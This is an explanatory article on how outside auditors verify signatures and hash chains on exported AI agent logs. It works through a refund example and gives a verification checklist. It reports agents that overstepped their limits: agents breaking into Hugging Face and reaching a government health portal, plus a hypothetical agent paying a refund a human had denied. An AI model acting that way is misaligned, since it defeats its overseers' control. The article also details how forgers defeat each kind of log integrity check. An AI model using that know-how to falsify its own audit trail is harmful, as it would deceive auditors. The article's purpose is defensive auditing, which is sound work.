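# Checking signatures on exported AI agent logs

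## What an exported agent log contains

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks by acting on other systems, such as by querying a database, sending an email or paying a refund. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, calls the tools and passes the results back to the model. The harness usually writes the log too. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that only the harness wrote the log in all sixteen agent frameworks it audited. The organisation that runs the agent is its operator. When an outsider wants to know what the agent did, the operator copies some or all of the log into a file, called an export, and hands it over.

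Exports often contain an integrity field, a value that the operator offers as evidence that nobody has altered the records. It might be the word "verified", a string of hexadecimal digits, or a signature. Only some integrity fields let the recipient detect a changed record, and a field's name doesn't reliably show which ones do.

### What one record holds

A log is a list of records, each covering one event. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, gives sample records. The action record contains an identifier, a time, the agent that acted, the user it acted for, the service it called, the operation it requested, and the permission it held, with its expiry time. It also references the earlier record of the prompt or instruction behind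 the action. The approval record contains the user's permissions before and after, and lists the user's approval as the trigger. All these records share a trace identifier, so an auditor can trace a payment to the approval that should have preceded it.

Formats differ in how much they keep. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a teaching example in which the record of a sent email includes the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, so a reader can establish which document was sent to whom. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, call for much more detail for studying accidents: the system prompt, the user's prompts, web pages and other external material that reached the model, its written reasoning, its responses and actions, and the inputs and outputs of each component of the harness. Tool arguments are particularly important.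 *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal on incident reporting, lists incorrect arguments and an inappropriate sequence of tools among the possible causes of incidents. It also proposes recording each tool's authentication tokens so that investigators can trace an action to an identity.

### Who asks for an export, and what they cannot see

Customers may need agent logs to resolve a dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. Without linked records from all three, the user cannot tell whom to ask for a refund. Auditors have a similar problem with payments. Laws such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in the United States require that someone authorised each transaction, but a traditional log may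 contain only "payment executed". Regulators also ask for logs, and the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging. Incident investigators read logs after something has gone wrong.

Hardly any of these people can inspect the system that produced the log, because it runs on the operator's machines and holds other customers' data and the operator's trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include redacted logs, with fuller ones available to investigators on request. They also note that complete logs may not last. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Outside investigators do sometimes get access on the operator's premises, but only briefly. After agents run by OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. Their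 report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), opens with a statement about what OpenAI had redacted.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached files on the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the access unauthorised. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported that the portal's archived code had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to bypass any restriction. A log of the agent's requests would be direct evidence on this question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agency that runs the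 portal learned of the episode from an email in which OpenAI offered "supporting evidence". If OpenAI supplied log extracts as part of that evidence, they would be an export, and the agency would have to judge them without access to the system that wrote them.

According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, an agent that records itself can produce useful measurements, but it cannot on its own give a third party non-repudiation, meaning evidence whose author cannot later disown it. Any assurance the reader gets has to come from the file plus something the reader obtained elsewhere.

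### Hashes, keys and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. The function SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit hash. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Computing a hash requires no secret. The same record can appear with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, which would change its hash, so the signer and reader also have to agree on one byte sequence for each record, called its canonical form.

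A hash chain ties records together by feeding each hash into the next:

```
h_i = SHA-256(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here r_i is the canonical form of record i, || means "followed by", and h_0 is a fixed starting value that the format defines. Altering the second record changes h_2, which changes h_3, and so on to the last hash, called the head. The head therefore depends on every record and on their order. The agent runtime zeroclawlabs documents this formula for its audit events, and the Python logging library auditchain writes it out record by record.

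Anyone can compute a hash, including someone who has just altered a record. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the writer computes from the data and a secret key. A person without the key cannot produce the right tag for altered data. The most common kind is HMAC, which uses a hash function to compute the tag. Checking a tag requires recomputing it with the same key, so anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one.

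Digital signatures use two keys. The signer keeps a private key and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures but can't use that key to make new ones. An operator can therefore give the public key to a thousand customers without letting any of them forge a log.

A successful check shows only that someone with the matching private key signed those bytes. It doesn't identify the signer, since anyone can generate a key pair and sign whatever they like. To connect the public key with the operator, the reader needs evidence from outside the export, such as a contract or a key the operator published before the dispute began. A public key obtained this way, or its fingerprint, is the reader's trust anchor.

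### An export of three records

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer's auditor receives this export:

| Record | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | The agent requests a refund of 4,800 euros | h_1 |
| r2 | A human reviewer denies the refund | h_2 |
| r3 | The agent pays the refund | h_3 |

Below the records stand a status flag, "verified: true", the head h_3 once more, an identifier for the signing key, and a signature. The operator made the signature with its private key over four items in a fixed order:

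```
signature = Sign(private key, format tag || log name || 3 || h_3)
```

The format tag identifies the kind of statement, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another purpose as a signature on a log. The log's name distinguishes this log from the operator's others, and the number 3 is the record count. The text of r2 is not among the four signed items, and the signature covers it only through h_3. A reader who does not recompute h_3 from the records has checked the signature on h_3 but not whether the records match it. The signature does not cover the status flag.

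These records are embarrassing for the operator because they show that the agent paid a refund that a human had refused. If someone with access to the file changed "denies" in r2 to "approves", the records would show an ordinary refund of 4,800 euros, with a request, an approval and a payment in the right order.

### Five kinds of integrity field

A **status flag** is a word or a true/false value, such as "verified", "valid" or "passed", that records the result of a check somebody ran earlier on another machine. The Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit, a software package for restricting and recording what agents do, has several. In Microsoft's *Audit Logging & Compliance*, a tutorial for the toolkit, the sample report for auditors has a field `chain_integrity_valid`, which the operator's own program fills in when it generates the report. The report also gives the number of events and a hash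 that depends on all of them, but it doesn't include the events, which a separate function exports. An auditor who receives only the report therefore can't recompute the hash or the flag. The tutorial also offers a template for storing entries in a database, in which the integrity check is a placeholder that returns "true" without reading any rows. The developer is supposed to replace it with a real check, according to a comment in the code, but if they forget, the flag will still be "true".

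A **stored hash** is a hash placed next to the data it covers, with no key and no link to other records. The toolkit also issues an attestation, a statement that a deployment has ten security controls. Microsoft's *Compliance Verification & Attestation* describes this attestation as signed, but the sample output contains `"passed": true` and a SHA-256 `attestation_hash`, with no signature or key. In the toolkit's basic mode, "passed" means that the program could load ten software components, which is not evidence of anything the agent did.

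**Hash chains** appear in all three formats. Each entry in the toolkit's audit log contains its own `entry_hash` and a `previous_hash`, along with the agent's identifier, the resource, the policy decision and the outcome. The toolkit also arranges the entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. Like the head of a chain, the root depends on every record. A reader who knows the root can confirm that an entry belongs under it without seeing the rest of the log. This takes only an inclusion proof, a handful of neighbouring hashes (about ten for a log of a thousand entries). The toolkit's inclusion proofs have their own status flag, `verified`.

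The usual problem with a **MAC** is that it is labelled a signature. When Microsoft's toolkit writes its log to disk, each line has a `content_hash`, a `previous_hash` and a field called `signature`, which is an HMAC made with a secret that the operator sets in the program. Similarly, zeroclawlabs documents an optional "HMAC-SHA256 signature", auditchain uses "signed" in the same sense, and so does Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, the guide to a program that coordinates several agents. This loose wording does little harm inside the operator's organization, but an outside reader has to find out what is needed to check the field. If checking it requires a secret that the operator must hand over, the field is a MAC, whatever its name.

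The remaining kind is a **signature value with a key identifier**, and two open formats handle the key differently. Clyra-AI's *Proof* (2026) defines a record format for agent actions and approvals. In version 0.4.5, a record has an `event` section (the tool, the action, the target), a `controls` section (such as whether the action was within its approved scope) and an `integrity` section with four fields: `record_hash`, `previous_record_hash`, `signing_key_id` and `signature`. The reader supplies the public key as an option to the verification program, and `signing_key_id` is a label that helps them pick the right one.

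libro, a general audit-logging library whose entries can carry an agent's identifier, produces a bundle called an `IntegrityProof`. In version 0.92.0 the bundle contains the entries, inclusion proofs for some or all of them, and a "signed tree head", which consists of the Merkle root, the number of entries, a time, a signature, the name of the signature algorithm and the complete public key. So the key arrives in the same file as the signature it is supposed to check. libro's `verify` function does not use that copy; the caller has to supply a key, which leaves the choice of trust anchor where it belongs, though nothing stops a hurried auditor from copying the key out of the bundle. The signature covers the root alone. The time stands outside it, and so does the entry count, which libro compares with the entries in the bundle instead. libro can also build a bundle with the signature and key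 left empty, and a second function, `verify_unsigned`, will report such a bundle as valid if its hashes agree with one another. Two auditors can therefore both report that libro found a bundle valid when only one of them checked a signature.

Like any reader of these formats, the auditor with the refund export has the file but has never seen the shop's systems and shares no secret with the operator. If someone changed r2 to "approved" before the file reached her, which of the five kinds of field would let her detect it?

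## What someone can forge under each kind of integrity field

Of the five kinds of field, only a signature would let the auditor detect the change to r2, and only if she recomputes the head and checks the signature under a trust anchor. With a status flag, the forger can leave the field as it is. With a hash or a chain, they can compute a correct new value. With a MAC, they can enter any value, because the auditor has no key to check it with.

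### Three adversaries

How much a forger can do depends on what they have access to.

The editor can change only the exported file. The editor could be an employee who forwards the export, or someone who has broken into a mailbox it passed through. The operator's own log still has "denies" in r2, so a second export would expose the change if the auditor asked for one.

The administrator can rewrite the log itself but does not have the operator's secret keys. Anyone else who can write to the log's database, including an intruder, is in the same position. Asking for a second export doesn't help, because it comes from the same altered log.

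The key holder can rewrite the log and has whatever secret key the integrity field depends on. This is usually the operator or the staff who run its signing system. A thief who has copied the key has the same power.

In each case the forger changes "denies" to "approves" in r2 and wants the auditor's checks to pass. Call the altered record r2'.

### Fields that anyone can recompute

If the integrity field is a status flag, a forger only has to change r2. The edit leaves the words "verified: true" in the file.

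A stored hash adds one step to a forgery. If r2 has its own SHA-256 hash beside it, the forger runs SHA-256 on the altered record r2' and pastes in the result. A stored hash does catch accidents, such as a damaged download, because accidental damage doesn't update the hash to match.

In a chain, h_1 depends only on r1 and stays as it was. The forger has to replace the two later hashes:

```
h_2' = SHA-256(h_1  || r2')
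h_3' = SHA-256(h_2' || r3)
```

The forger also overwrites the copy of the head below the records. In a log of n records, changing record k requires n − k + 1 new hashes, and a laptop can compute a million of them in seconds. An auditor who recomputes the whole chain will get h_3', which matches the head in the file. The chain alone therefore detects an edit to r2 only if the forger fails to update the hashes that depend on it. It does leave the auditor with less to verify, because if she can establish that the 256-bit head is genuine, she has established that every record is genuine.

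A MAC requires a secret key. If the operator has put an HMAC tag on the head, a forger must produce a new tag for h_3', which neither the editor nor the administrator can compute without the key. In practice the administrator may well have it. The harness uses the key every time it writes a record, so the key tends to be stored on the same machine as the log, and an administrator who can read it there is also a key holder.

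In any case, to an auditor without the key a correct tag and 64 random hexadecimal digits look the same.

### Three ways to treat a signature

If the auditor sees a signature in the file but doesn't check it, the editor can recompute h_2 and h_3 and leave the old signature in place. The auditor won't notice that it no longer matches the head. Software that only tests whether the signature field is filled in has the same weakness, and some real verifiers have made similar mistakes.

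Now suppose she checks the signature with a public key that came inside the export. The editor generates a new key pair in a fraction of a second, signs the same four items with h_3' in place of h_3, and replaces both the signature and the public key. The check passes, and the verification program has made no error, since the signature matches that key.

Finally, suppose she checks the signature against a trust anchor, such as a public key printed in the shop's contract. The editor needs a signature on h_3' that verifies under that key, but doesn't have the private key to make one. The old signature covers h_3, so it won't verify for h_3'.

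To keep the old signature, the editor would need altered records that lead to the same h_3, which requires finding a collision (two different inputs with the same hash). The signature also covers the count, so both versions have three records. In the original, h_3 is the hash of h_2 || r3, and in the altered version it is the hash of h_2' followed by some last record. If those two inputs differ, they are a collision. If they are identical, then h_2 = h_2', because a hash is always exactly 256 bits and the input can be split in only one way. Since r2 and r2' differ, the inputs that produced h_2 and h_2' also differ, so they are a collision. Nobody has ever found a collision for SHA-256.

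The administrator faces the same obstacles, but only for a log that the operator has already signed. If the operator signs at the moment of export, an administrator who changes r2 the day before doesn't need to forge a signature, because the signing program computes h_3' from the altered log and signs it. An administrator who can rerun the program on an altered log can do the same after an earlier export, which makes access to the program almost as useful as the key. To prevent both attacks, the operator has to sign records soon after the harness writes them, and the signing program has to refuse to sign a second, different head for the same log and record count.

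The key holder can still write r2', recompute h_2 and h_3, and sign the result, and nothing in the file prevents this. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges this limit in *NovaFabric*, which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs. Verification in that system assumes, among other things, that the recording software captures events faithfully, that whoever keeps the signing key is honest, and that the verifier gets the trusted key independently of the bundle. Someone with the key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it. This is a problem in the refund case, because the operator holds the key and has the strongest motive to change r2. The signature still commits the operator to one version. If two auditors find that they hold different signed heads for the same log and record count, they can prove that someone with the key signed both.

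The table shows what each adversary has to change so that a reader who recomputes the hashes accepts r2'.

| Field, and what the reader does with it | Editor | Administrator | Key holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status flag | r2 only | r2 only | r2 only |
| Stored hash | r2 and one hash | r2 and one hash | r2 and one hash |
| Hash chain | r2, h_2, h_3 | r2, h_2, h_3 | r2, h_2, h_3 |
| MAC, reader has no key | r2, h_2, h_3; any tag will do | r2, h_2, h_3; any tag will do | r2, h_2, h_3; any tag will do |
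| MAC, reader has the key | Cannot | Cannot, if the key is out of reach | r2, h_2, h_3 and a new tag; the reader could do this too |
| Signature, unchecked | r2, h_2, h_3 | r2, h_2, h_3 | r2, h_2, h_3 |
| Signature, public key taken from the export | r2, h_2, h_3, a new key pair and a new signature | Same as the editor | r2, h_2, h_3 and a new signature |
| Signature, checked under a trust anchor | Cannot | Cannot, if the operator signed first and won't sign again | r2, h_2, h_3 and a new signature |

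### What "cannot forge" means

*A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest, 1988) defines exactly what "cannot" means in the last row. The paper criticizes the earlier habit of calling signature schemes secure without specifying the kind of attack. It ranks what an attacker might achieve and, separately, how much help the attacker might have. It then requires that even an attacker with the most help be unable to achieve the least of these results.

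The smallest achievement is an existential forgery, a valid signature on at least one message that the signer never signed, even a meaningless one. The most help is an adaptive chosen-message attack, in which the attacker gets the real signer to sign any messages they like, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. A scheme is unforgeable if an attacker with all that help still can't sign a single additional message. Cryptographers usually write this as a game between an attacker and a referee:

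1. The referee generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker sends messages m_1, ..., m_q, one at a time, and the referee returns a signature on each.
3. The attacker outputs a message m* and a value s*.
4. The attacker wins if s* passes the check for m* under the public key and m* is not one of m_1, ..., m_q.

Let k be the security parameter, which the signer picks and which sets the key length. The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker who runs in time polynomial in k has a negligible chance of winning. A chance is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it is below 1/p(k) once k is large enough.

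Any customer can choose part of what the operator signs, because customers' words end up in the agent logs. Goldwasser and colleagues give the similar example of a notary, who signs more or less arbitrary documents on demand. Some early signature schemes failed when attackers could choose what was signed. In basic RSA, the signature on a product of two numbers is the product of their signatures, so an attacker who obtains signatures on two well-chosen numbers can multiply those signatures to forge one on the product of the numbers. Modern RSA signing hashes and pads the message first, which removes that relationship.

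The definition relies on several assumptions, and most of the gaps in the table come from them. The first is that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that forging a signature in their scheme is as hard as factoring large numbers, but nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, depends on a different unproven assumption, that discrete logarithms on an elliptic curve are hard to compute.

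The game also assumes that the referee never leaks the private key and that everyone checks signatures under the public key from step 1. It therefore offers no protection against someone who holds the private key. An editor who swaps the public key in an export hasn't won the game, because the game uses a different key. The auditor needs a trust anchor to make sure she is checking signatures under the public key from step 1, as in step 4.

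Step 4 also excludes messages that the signer actually signed. Goldwasser and colleagues state explicitly that obtaining a genuine signature from the signer is not forgery. The administrator who gets the signing program to sign an altered log therefore hasn't broken the signature scheme, and a stronger scheme wouldn't prevent this.

### Why a MAC cannot serve an outside reader

A good MAC passes almost the same test, since an attacker who has seen tags on messages of their choice still can't produce a tag for a new one. But checking a tag requires the secret key, which leaves the operator with three poor options when an outsider asks for proof.

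If the operator keeps the key to itself, the auditor can't check the tag. If it gives her the key, she can check the tag, but she could also have made it. The shop can then accuse her of forging the log if the refund dispute goes to court, and the tag won't settle who is right. When a thousand customers share the same key, each of them can forge logs that the others will accept. Giving each customer a separate key prevents this, but a customer still can't use the tag to convince anyone else that a log is genuine. The operator can also offer to check the tag for the auditor and report the result, which gives her a status flag.

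agent-bom's *Audit Chain vs Compliance Signing*, the documentation of a tool that keeps an audit log and exports compliance reports, separates the two jobs for this reason. The tool protects its internal log with a chain of HMACs, and checking that chain takes either the shared key or a request to the operator's server. It signs exported compliance reports with Ed25519, and an auditor can check those offline with the public key alone. The documentation states that the HMAC chain does not give an external party non-repudiation, and does not show that a JSON export is unmodified once it has left the server. Exports of the audit log itself still include each entry's `hmac_signature`, which an outsider without the key can't use.

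According to the same documentation, the Ed25519 signature doesn't prove that the right person authorised an export, or that an action appears in the full log. So it tells auditors to look up the log entry for the export as well, and to compare details such as the customer account, the expiry date and the key identifier. But an outside auditor has to trust the operator's server to report whether its own chain is intact. The lookup can therefore expose tampering by someone who doesn't control the server, but not by the operator.

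The public key is also available from the operator's server. Someone with access only to the file can't replace the key on the server, but an administrator who also controls the server could. The auditor is better off if she saved the key's fingerprint before the dispute began.

### Linked timestamps and the dishonest signer

Chaining hashes to protect records comes from work on timestamps. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, wanted a way to show when someone had written a digital document. A lab notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages is hard to alter without leaving marks, but an edit to a file needn't leave any trace on the disk. They therefore aimed "to time-stamp the data, not the medium".

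In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, clients send hashes of their documents to a timestamping service, which returns a signed and numbered certificate for each. Haber and Stornetta didn't want to have to trust the service, since neither hashes nor signatures stop it from signing a false date. So each certificate also contains the previous client's document hash and a hash of the earlier links, and the service tells each client who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that the two fit together, and continue along the chain in either direction as far as they like. To back-date a document, the service would have to change certificates that other clients already hold. The only remaining fraud, they wrote, is to invent a chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

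This protection comes from the copies that other people hold. Haber and Stornetta note that the links constrain the dates even without signatures. Their later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, says the scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on "the reliable availability of certain hash values". An operator who keeps an entire hash chain on its own machine has the hash functions, but no other clients hold copies of the hashes, so the fraud that Haber and Stornetta thought laborious takes a few seconds. A signature under a trust anchor still protects against the editor and the administrator. To detect a change by the operator, the auditor needs a chain head that someone else has held since before the change, which an outside checkpoint provides.

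### Protecting old records after a key theft

If a log is signed with one fixed key, someone who steals it can rewrite the whole log, including records from years before the theft. Forward security limits the damage by having the signer regularly replace the key and erase the old one, with keys generated so that nobody can work out an earlier key from a later one. In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee, who published on the subject in 1997, with first defining this property for audit logs.

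Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, applied the idea to a log on a machine that an attacker might one day capture. They give the steps in an earlier conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine starts with a secret key A_0, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, and keeping the notation of the refund log, it does two things for each record:

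```
z_i     = MAC(A_i, h_i)
A_(i+1) = Hash("Increment Hash" || A_i)
```

The first line makes a tag for the current hash in the chain and the second makes the next key. The machine then erases A_i. After the third record, the only key in its memory is A_4. A thief who breaks in then can compute A_5 and every later key, but would have to run the hash function backwards to get A_3 or A_2. Without those keys, the thief can't make the new tags z_2 and z_3 needed to change r2 undetected. The trusted machine still knows A_0, so it can recompute every key and check every tag.

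A verifier has to check every tag. Schneier and Kelsey held that a correct tag on any hash is in effect a tag on all the records before it, so their procedure for a visiting verifier checks only the last one. In 2008, Ma and Tsudik showed how a thief can exploit this, in what they call a delayed detection attack. Suppose the thief steals the key A_4, changes r2, recomputes h_2 and h_3, and leaves the old tags z_2 and z_3 in place. The thief then adds a fourth record with a correct tag under A_4. The verifier recomputes the chain and sends the last hash and the last tag to the trusted machine, which confirms that they match. The change is detected only when somebody checks z_2 or z_3.

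Schneier and Kelsey used MACs, so outside readers can't check their logs either. Only the trusted machine can check the tags, and whoever controls it can forge the entire log. Jason Holt's Logcrypt (2006) moved the scheme to public-key signatures. According to Ma and Tsudik, this eliminated the online server and the delayed detection attack. Kelsey said that signatures made such logs "far more practical", in a message reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006).

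In a simple forward-secure signature scheme, the operator publishes its first public key, which serves as the auditor's trust anchor. Each day the signing program uses the current private key to sign that day's heads along with the date. At the end of the day it generates a new key pair, signs the new public key with the current private key, and then erases that private key. To check a record from day 12, the auditor starts at the anchor, follows the signed public keys to day 12, and accepts only a signature under that day's key. Someone who steals the private key on day 30 can sign anything for day 30 and after, but nothing for day 12.

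Forward security depends on erasing old private keys. If a copy of one survives in a backup, a thief can use it to forge that day's records. An operator can also choose to keep its old keys, so forward security protects against thieves but not against dishonest operators. It also can't protect records written after the theft, because Schneier and Kelsey note that the machine will then write whatever the attacker wants. Kelsey adds in his message that these logs only work if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. Ma and Tsudik also found that none of the three schemes detects a thief who deletes the newest records, a separate problem that outside checkpoints address.

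### Is a hash chain enough on write-once storage?

An operator might object that it doesn't need signatures because it keeps its log on write-once storage, which lets people add data but not overwrite it. If nobody can change r2 on the disk, a hash chain seems to be enough.

Write-once storage can prevent someone from deleting log entries, which signatures can't do. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that cryptographic methods can only reveal a deletion afterwards, and that preventing one takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

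But the auditor has only a file that somebody copied from the disk, and the editor can change that file as easily as any other. Haber and Stornetta's point about data and media applies here, because the protection belongs to the disk and doesn't cover records copied from it.

The administrator can't overwrite r2 on the disk, but they can write the whole log to a new disk with r2' in its place, recompute the chain, and present the new disk as the original. A patent application, *Method And Apparatus For Tamper-proof Wirte-once-read-many Computer Storage*, describes this attack, in which an insider swaps in a replacement device with altered data and matching checksums. It adds that keyed checksums may not stop the insider, who is likely to have access to the keys while they are in use.

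The objection does hold in one arrangement. Suppose a separate company runs the write-once store, the operator can't replace what is in it, and the auditor gets h_3 directly from that company. She can then recompute the chain from her export and compare the result with h_3, without a signature from the operator. This works because h_3, like a trust anchor, reached her from outside the export. A trust anchor is less trouble, because one public key works for every export until the operator changes it, whereas she needs a new head each time the log grows. However, if the operator changes r2 after the other company has stored h_3, her comparison will fail, whereas a signature check would pass if the operator signed the new version.

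## How a third party re-verifies an export, step by step

To check the refund export, the auditor needs the file, a few facts from outside it, and a program the operator didn't supply. The steps below assume that export's format, in which one signature covers the log's name, record count and head.

1. Before opening the export, obtain the operator's public key, the log's name and the period the log should cover from somewhere else. A forger who controls the file can put a matching key in it. An operator asked about April could also hand over a genuine log for March, or one from a different agent, and its signature would be valid.
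2. Parse the file strictly, reject it if any record contains the same field name twice, and disregard every status field. If r2 contains both `"decision": "denied"` and `"decision": "approved"`, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. The verification program could then check one decision while the auditor's screen shows the other.
3. Rebuild the exact bytes that the operator signed, either from a preserved copy or by putting the data into canonical form. One extra space makes a genuine signature fail.
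4. Take the signature algorithm from the trusted key and never from the export, where a forger can name any algorithm they like. Then establish that the key was in service, and that nobody had revoked it, when the operator signed.
5. Verify the signature. A missing signature counts as invalid, since otherwise a forger could avoid the check by deleting it.
6. Recompute every hash and link from the records, then compare the record count and the head with the signed values. The signature covers the text of r2 only through h_3.
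7. Confirm that every field the conclusion relies on lies inside the signed bytes. If the approver's name appears only in a summary above the records, the signature doesn't protect it.
8. Report each check separately as valid, invalid or unverifiable. A check is unverifiable if the auditor lacks something it requires, such as the public key for that year. This is not evidence of tampering, but it isn't a pass either.

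*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman), which specifies a canonical form for JSON, requires a similar order. Before a program acts on signed data, it must parse the data strictly, then check it against the format's conventions, then verify the signature, and it must abort if any step fails. An auditor can continue after a failure to find out what went wrong, as long as she doesn't rely on the records.

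Two recent designs follow parts of this procedure. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes a verifier for messages between agents from different organisations. Its revised version requires the message, the sender's key identifier and the signature under every policy setting, so no setting turns off the signature check. *Janus* (2026) describes an agent logging system whose verifier reports each finding by severity. When run without a key, the system's audit command reports that it has not authenticated the log.

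### The refund export, intact and altered

Suppose the auditor has the operator's public key from the shop's contract, knows that the log's name is "shop-refunds", and received the export on 3 May. According to the contract, the key entered service in January, and the operator has not revoked the key. She reads the record count and the head from the file, combines them with the format tag and the log name, and checks the signature over the result. She then recomputes the hashes from the three records.

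The table shows what she finds in the intact export and in two altered ones. In both altered exports, someone has changed "denies" to "approves" in r2.

| Check | Intact | Only r2 altered | r2 altered, h_2 and h_3 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parsing | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Key in service and unrevoked | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Signature over name, count and head | Valid | Valid | **Invalid** |
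| Recomputed hashes match those in the file | Valid | **Invalid from h_2 on** | Valid |
| Count and recomputed head match the signed values | Valid | **Invalid (head)** | Unverifiable, as no valid signature covers them |

If the forger changed only r2, the file still contains the old h_3, so the signature is still valid and a program that checks only the signature would accept the false record. If the forger also recomputed the hashes, the chain is consistent but the signature is invalid, so a program that checks only the chain would accept the false record.

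A program can avoid the first mistake by never reading the head from the file:

```
h = h_0
for each record r:
    h = SHA-256(h || canonical(r))
verify(trusted key,
       encode(format tag, log name, number of records, h),
       signature)
```

Both altered exports now fail at the last line, and nobody can forget to compare the heads, but a failure no longer shows where the problem is. Comparing each recomputed hash with the one in the file helps, because the first mismatch usually identifies the altered record.

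The function `encode` has to mark where each item ends. If it just joined the items' text, a log called "refunds1" with 3 records and a log called "refunds" with 13 would both produce "refunds13". If the two logs also had the same head, a signature on one would be valid for the other.

### Where the key should come from

Operators normally publish their own public keys, but whoever controls the place where a key is published can replace it later. An intruder could do this to pass off forged logs, and the operator could do it to disown a damaging log by claiming it never used the key that signed it.

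A dated copy of the key, held by someone other than the operator, protects against both. If no contract contains the key, the auditor can download it early, record the date, and compare its fingerprint with those of other customers' copies. The comparison would also expose an operator that gives different keys to different readers.

Another party can vouch for the key. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes running the AI system inside a protected area of a processor, which signs a statement about the software and its output. The verifier checks this signature using certificates from the processor's manufacturer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili plans an option based on Sigstore, a public signing service, in which a certificate recorded in a public log links the key to a login identity. In both designs the verifier has to trust the other party instead,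 which is an improvement if that party has no interest in the dispute.

#### Choosing the algorithm

A verification program that takes the algorithm's name from the export can accept a forged log even when it has the right key. Suppose the program supports both Ed25519 and HMAC. Anyone who has the operator's public key can alter the log, write "HMAC" in the algorithm field, and compute a tag over the altered log using that key as the secret. The program then loads the trusted public key, treats it as an HMAC secret, and accepts the tag. To prevent this, the auditor should store the algorithm's name with the trusted key and have the program reject any other algorithm.

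#### Rotation and revocation

Operators replace, or rotate, their signing keys from time to time, so the verifier needs to know which key signed a given log. Canva, a design-software company, publishes its public keys in a JSON Web Key Set (JWKS), a standard format for lists of keys. Each key has an identifier, `kid`, which recipients of Canva's signed notifications can use to pick the right key during a rotation. TKeeper, a signing service, includes a key version number in each signed event, according to its *Audit Logging* documentation.

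A key identifier should only select among keys that the auditor already trusts. If it matches none of them, the result is unverifiable, and the program should not fetch a key from an address in the export. The auditor also needs to keep old public keys and the dates each was in use, because someone may need to check a log years after the operator has removed the old key from its website.

Revocation is harder, because the auditor can't trust a date inside the signed data once someone has stolen the key. If a thief copied the key on 10 March, they can sign a log in April and date it February. The auditor needs evidence from outside the log that the signature existed before the theft, such as her own record of receiving the export or an independent timestamp. The checklist for verifiers in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* requires a timestamp from a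 trusted authority that predates any dispute. Without such evidence, she should report a signature under a stolen key as unverifiable. The same evidence helps against an operator that falsely reports a theft to disown an old log.

### Rebuilding the signed bytes

It is safest to keep the exact bytes that were signed. Turnkey, which sends signed notifications to its customers' servers, tells customers to read the raw text before any software parses it, because parsing and re-serialising the text may produce something different from what Turnkey signed. Similarly, when engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek built a check for the signatures that ChatGPT attaches to web requests, their program had to reproduce every newline, every quotation mark and the order of the components exactly.

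Original bytes often don't survive, for example because a database has split the records into columns. The verifier then has to rebuild them in canonical form. Under RFC 8785, a program removes the spaces between elements, sorts the fields of every object by name, leaves lists in their original order, writes each string and number in one fixed way, and encodes the result in UTF-8. For example:

```
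{ "decision": "denied", "amount": 4800.00 }
{"amount":4800,"decision":"denied"}
```

If the signature is stored in the same object as the log data, the verifier saves its value, removes the signature field, and puts the remaining data into canonical form before checking the signature.

Numbers cause the most serious problems. RFC 8785 treats every number as a 64-bit floating-point value, which can't represent every whole number above 2^53, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. A typical JavaScript program therefore reads refund number 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. The two refunds then have the same canonical form and hash, so a forger could replace one number with the other without breaking the chain. RFC 8785 requires numbers to fit the 64-bit format and recommends writing longer ones as strings, so a strict verifier should reject any number that changes when the program reads it. Programs can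 also write ordinary amounts differently. Python's standard JSON library writes the floating-point number 4800 as `4800.0`, but RFC 8785 requires `4800`.

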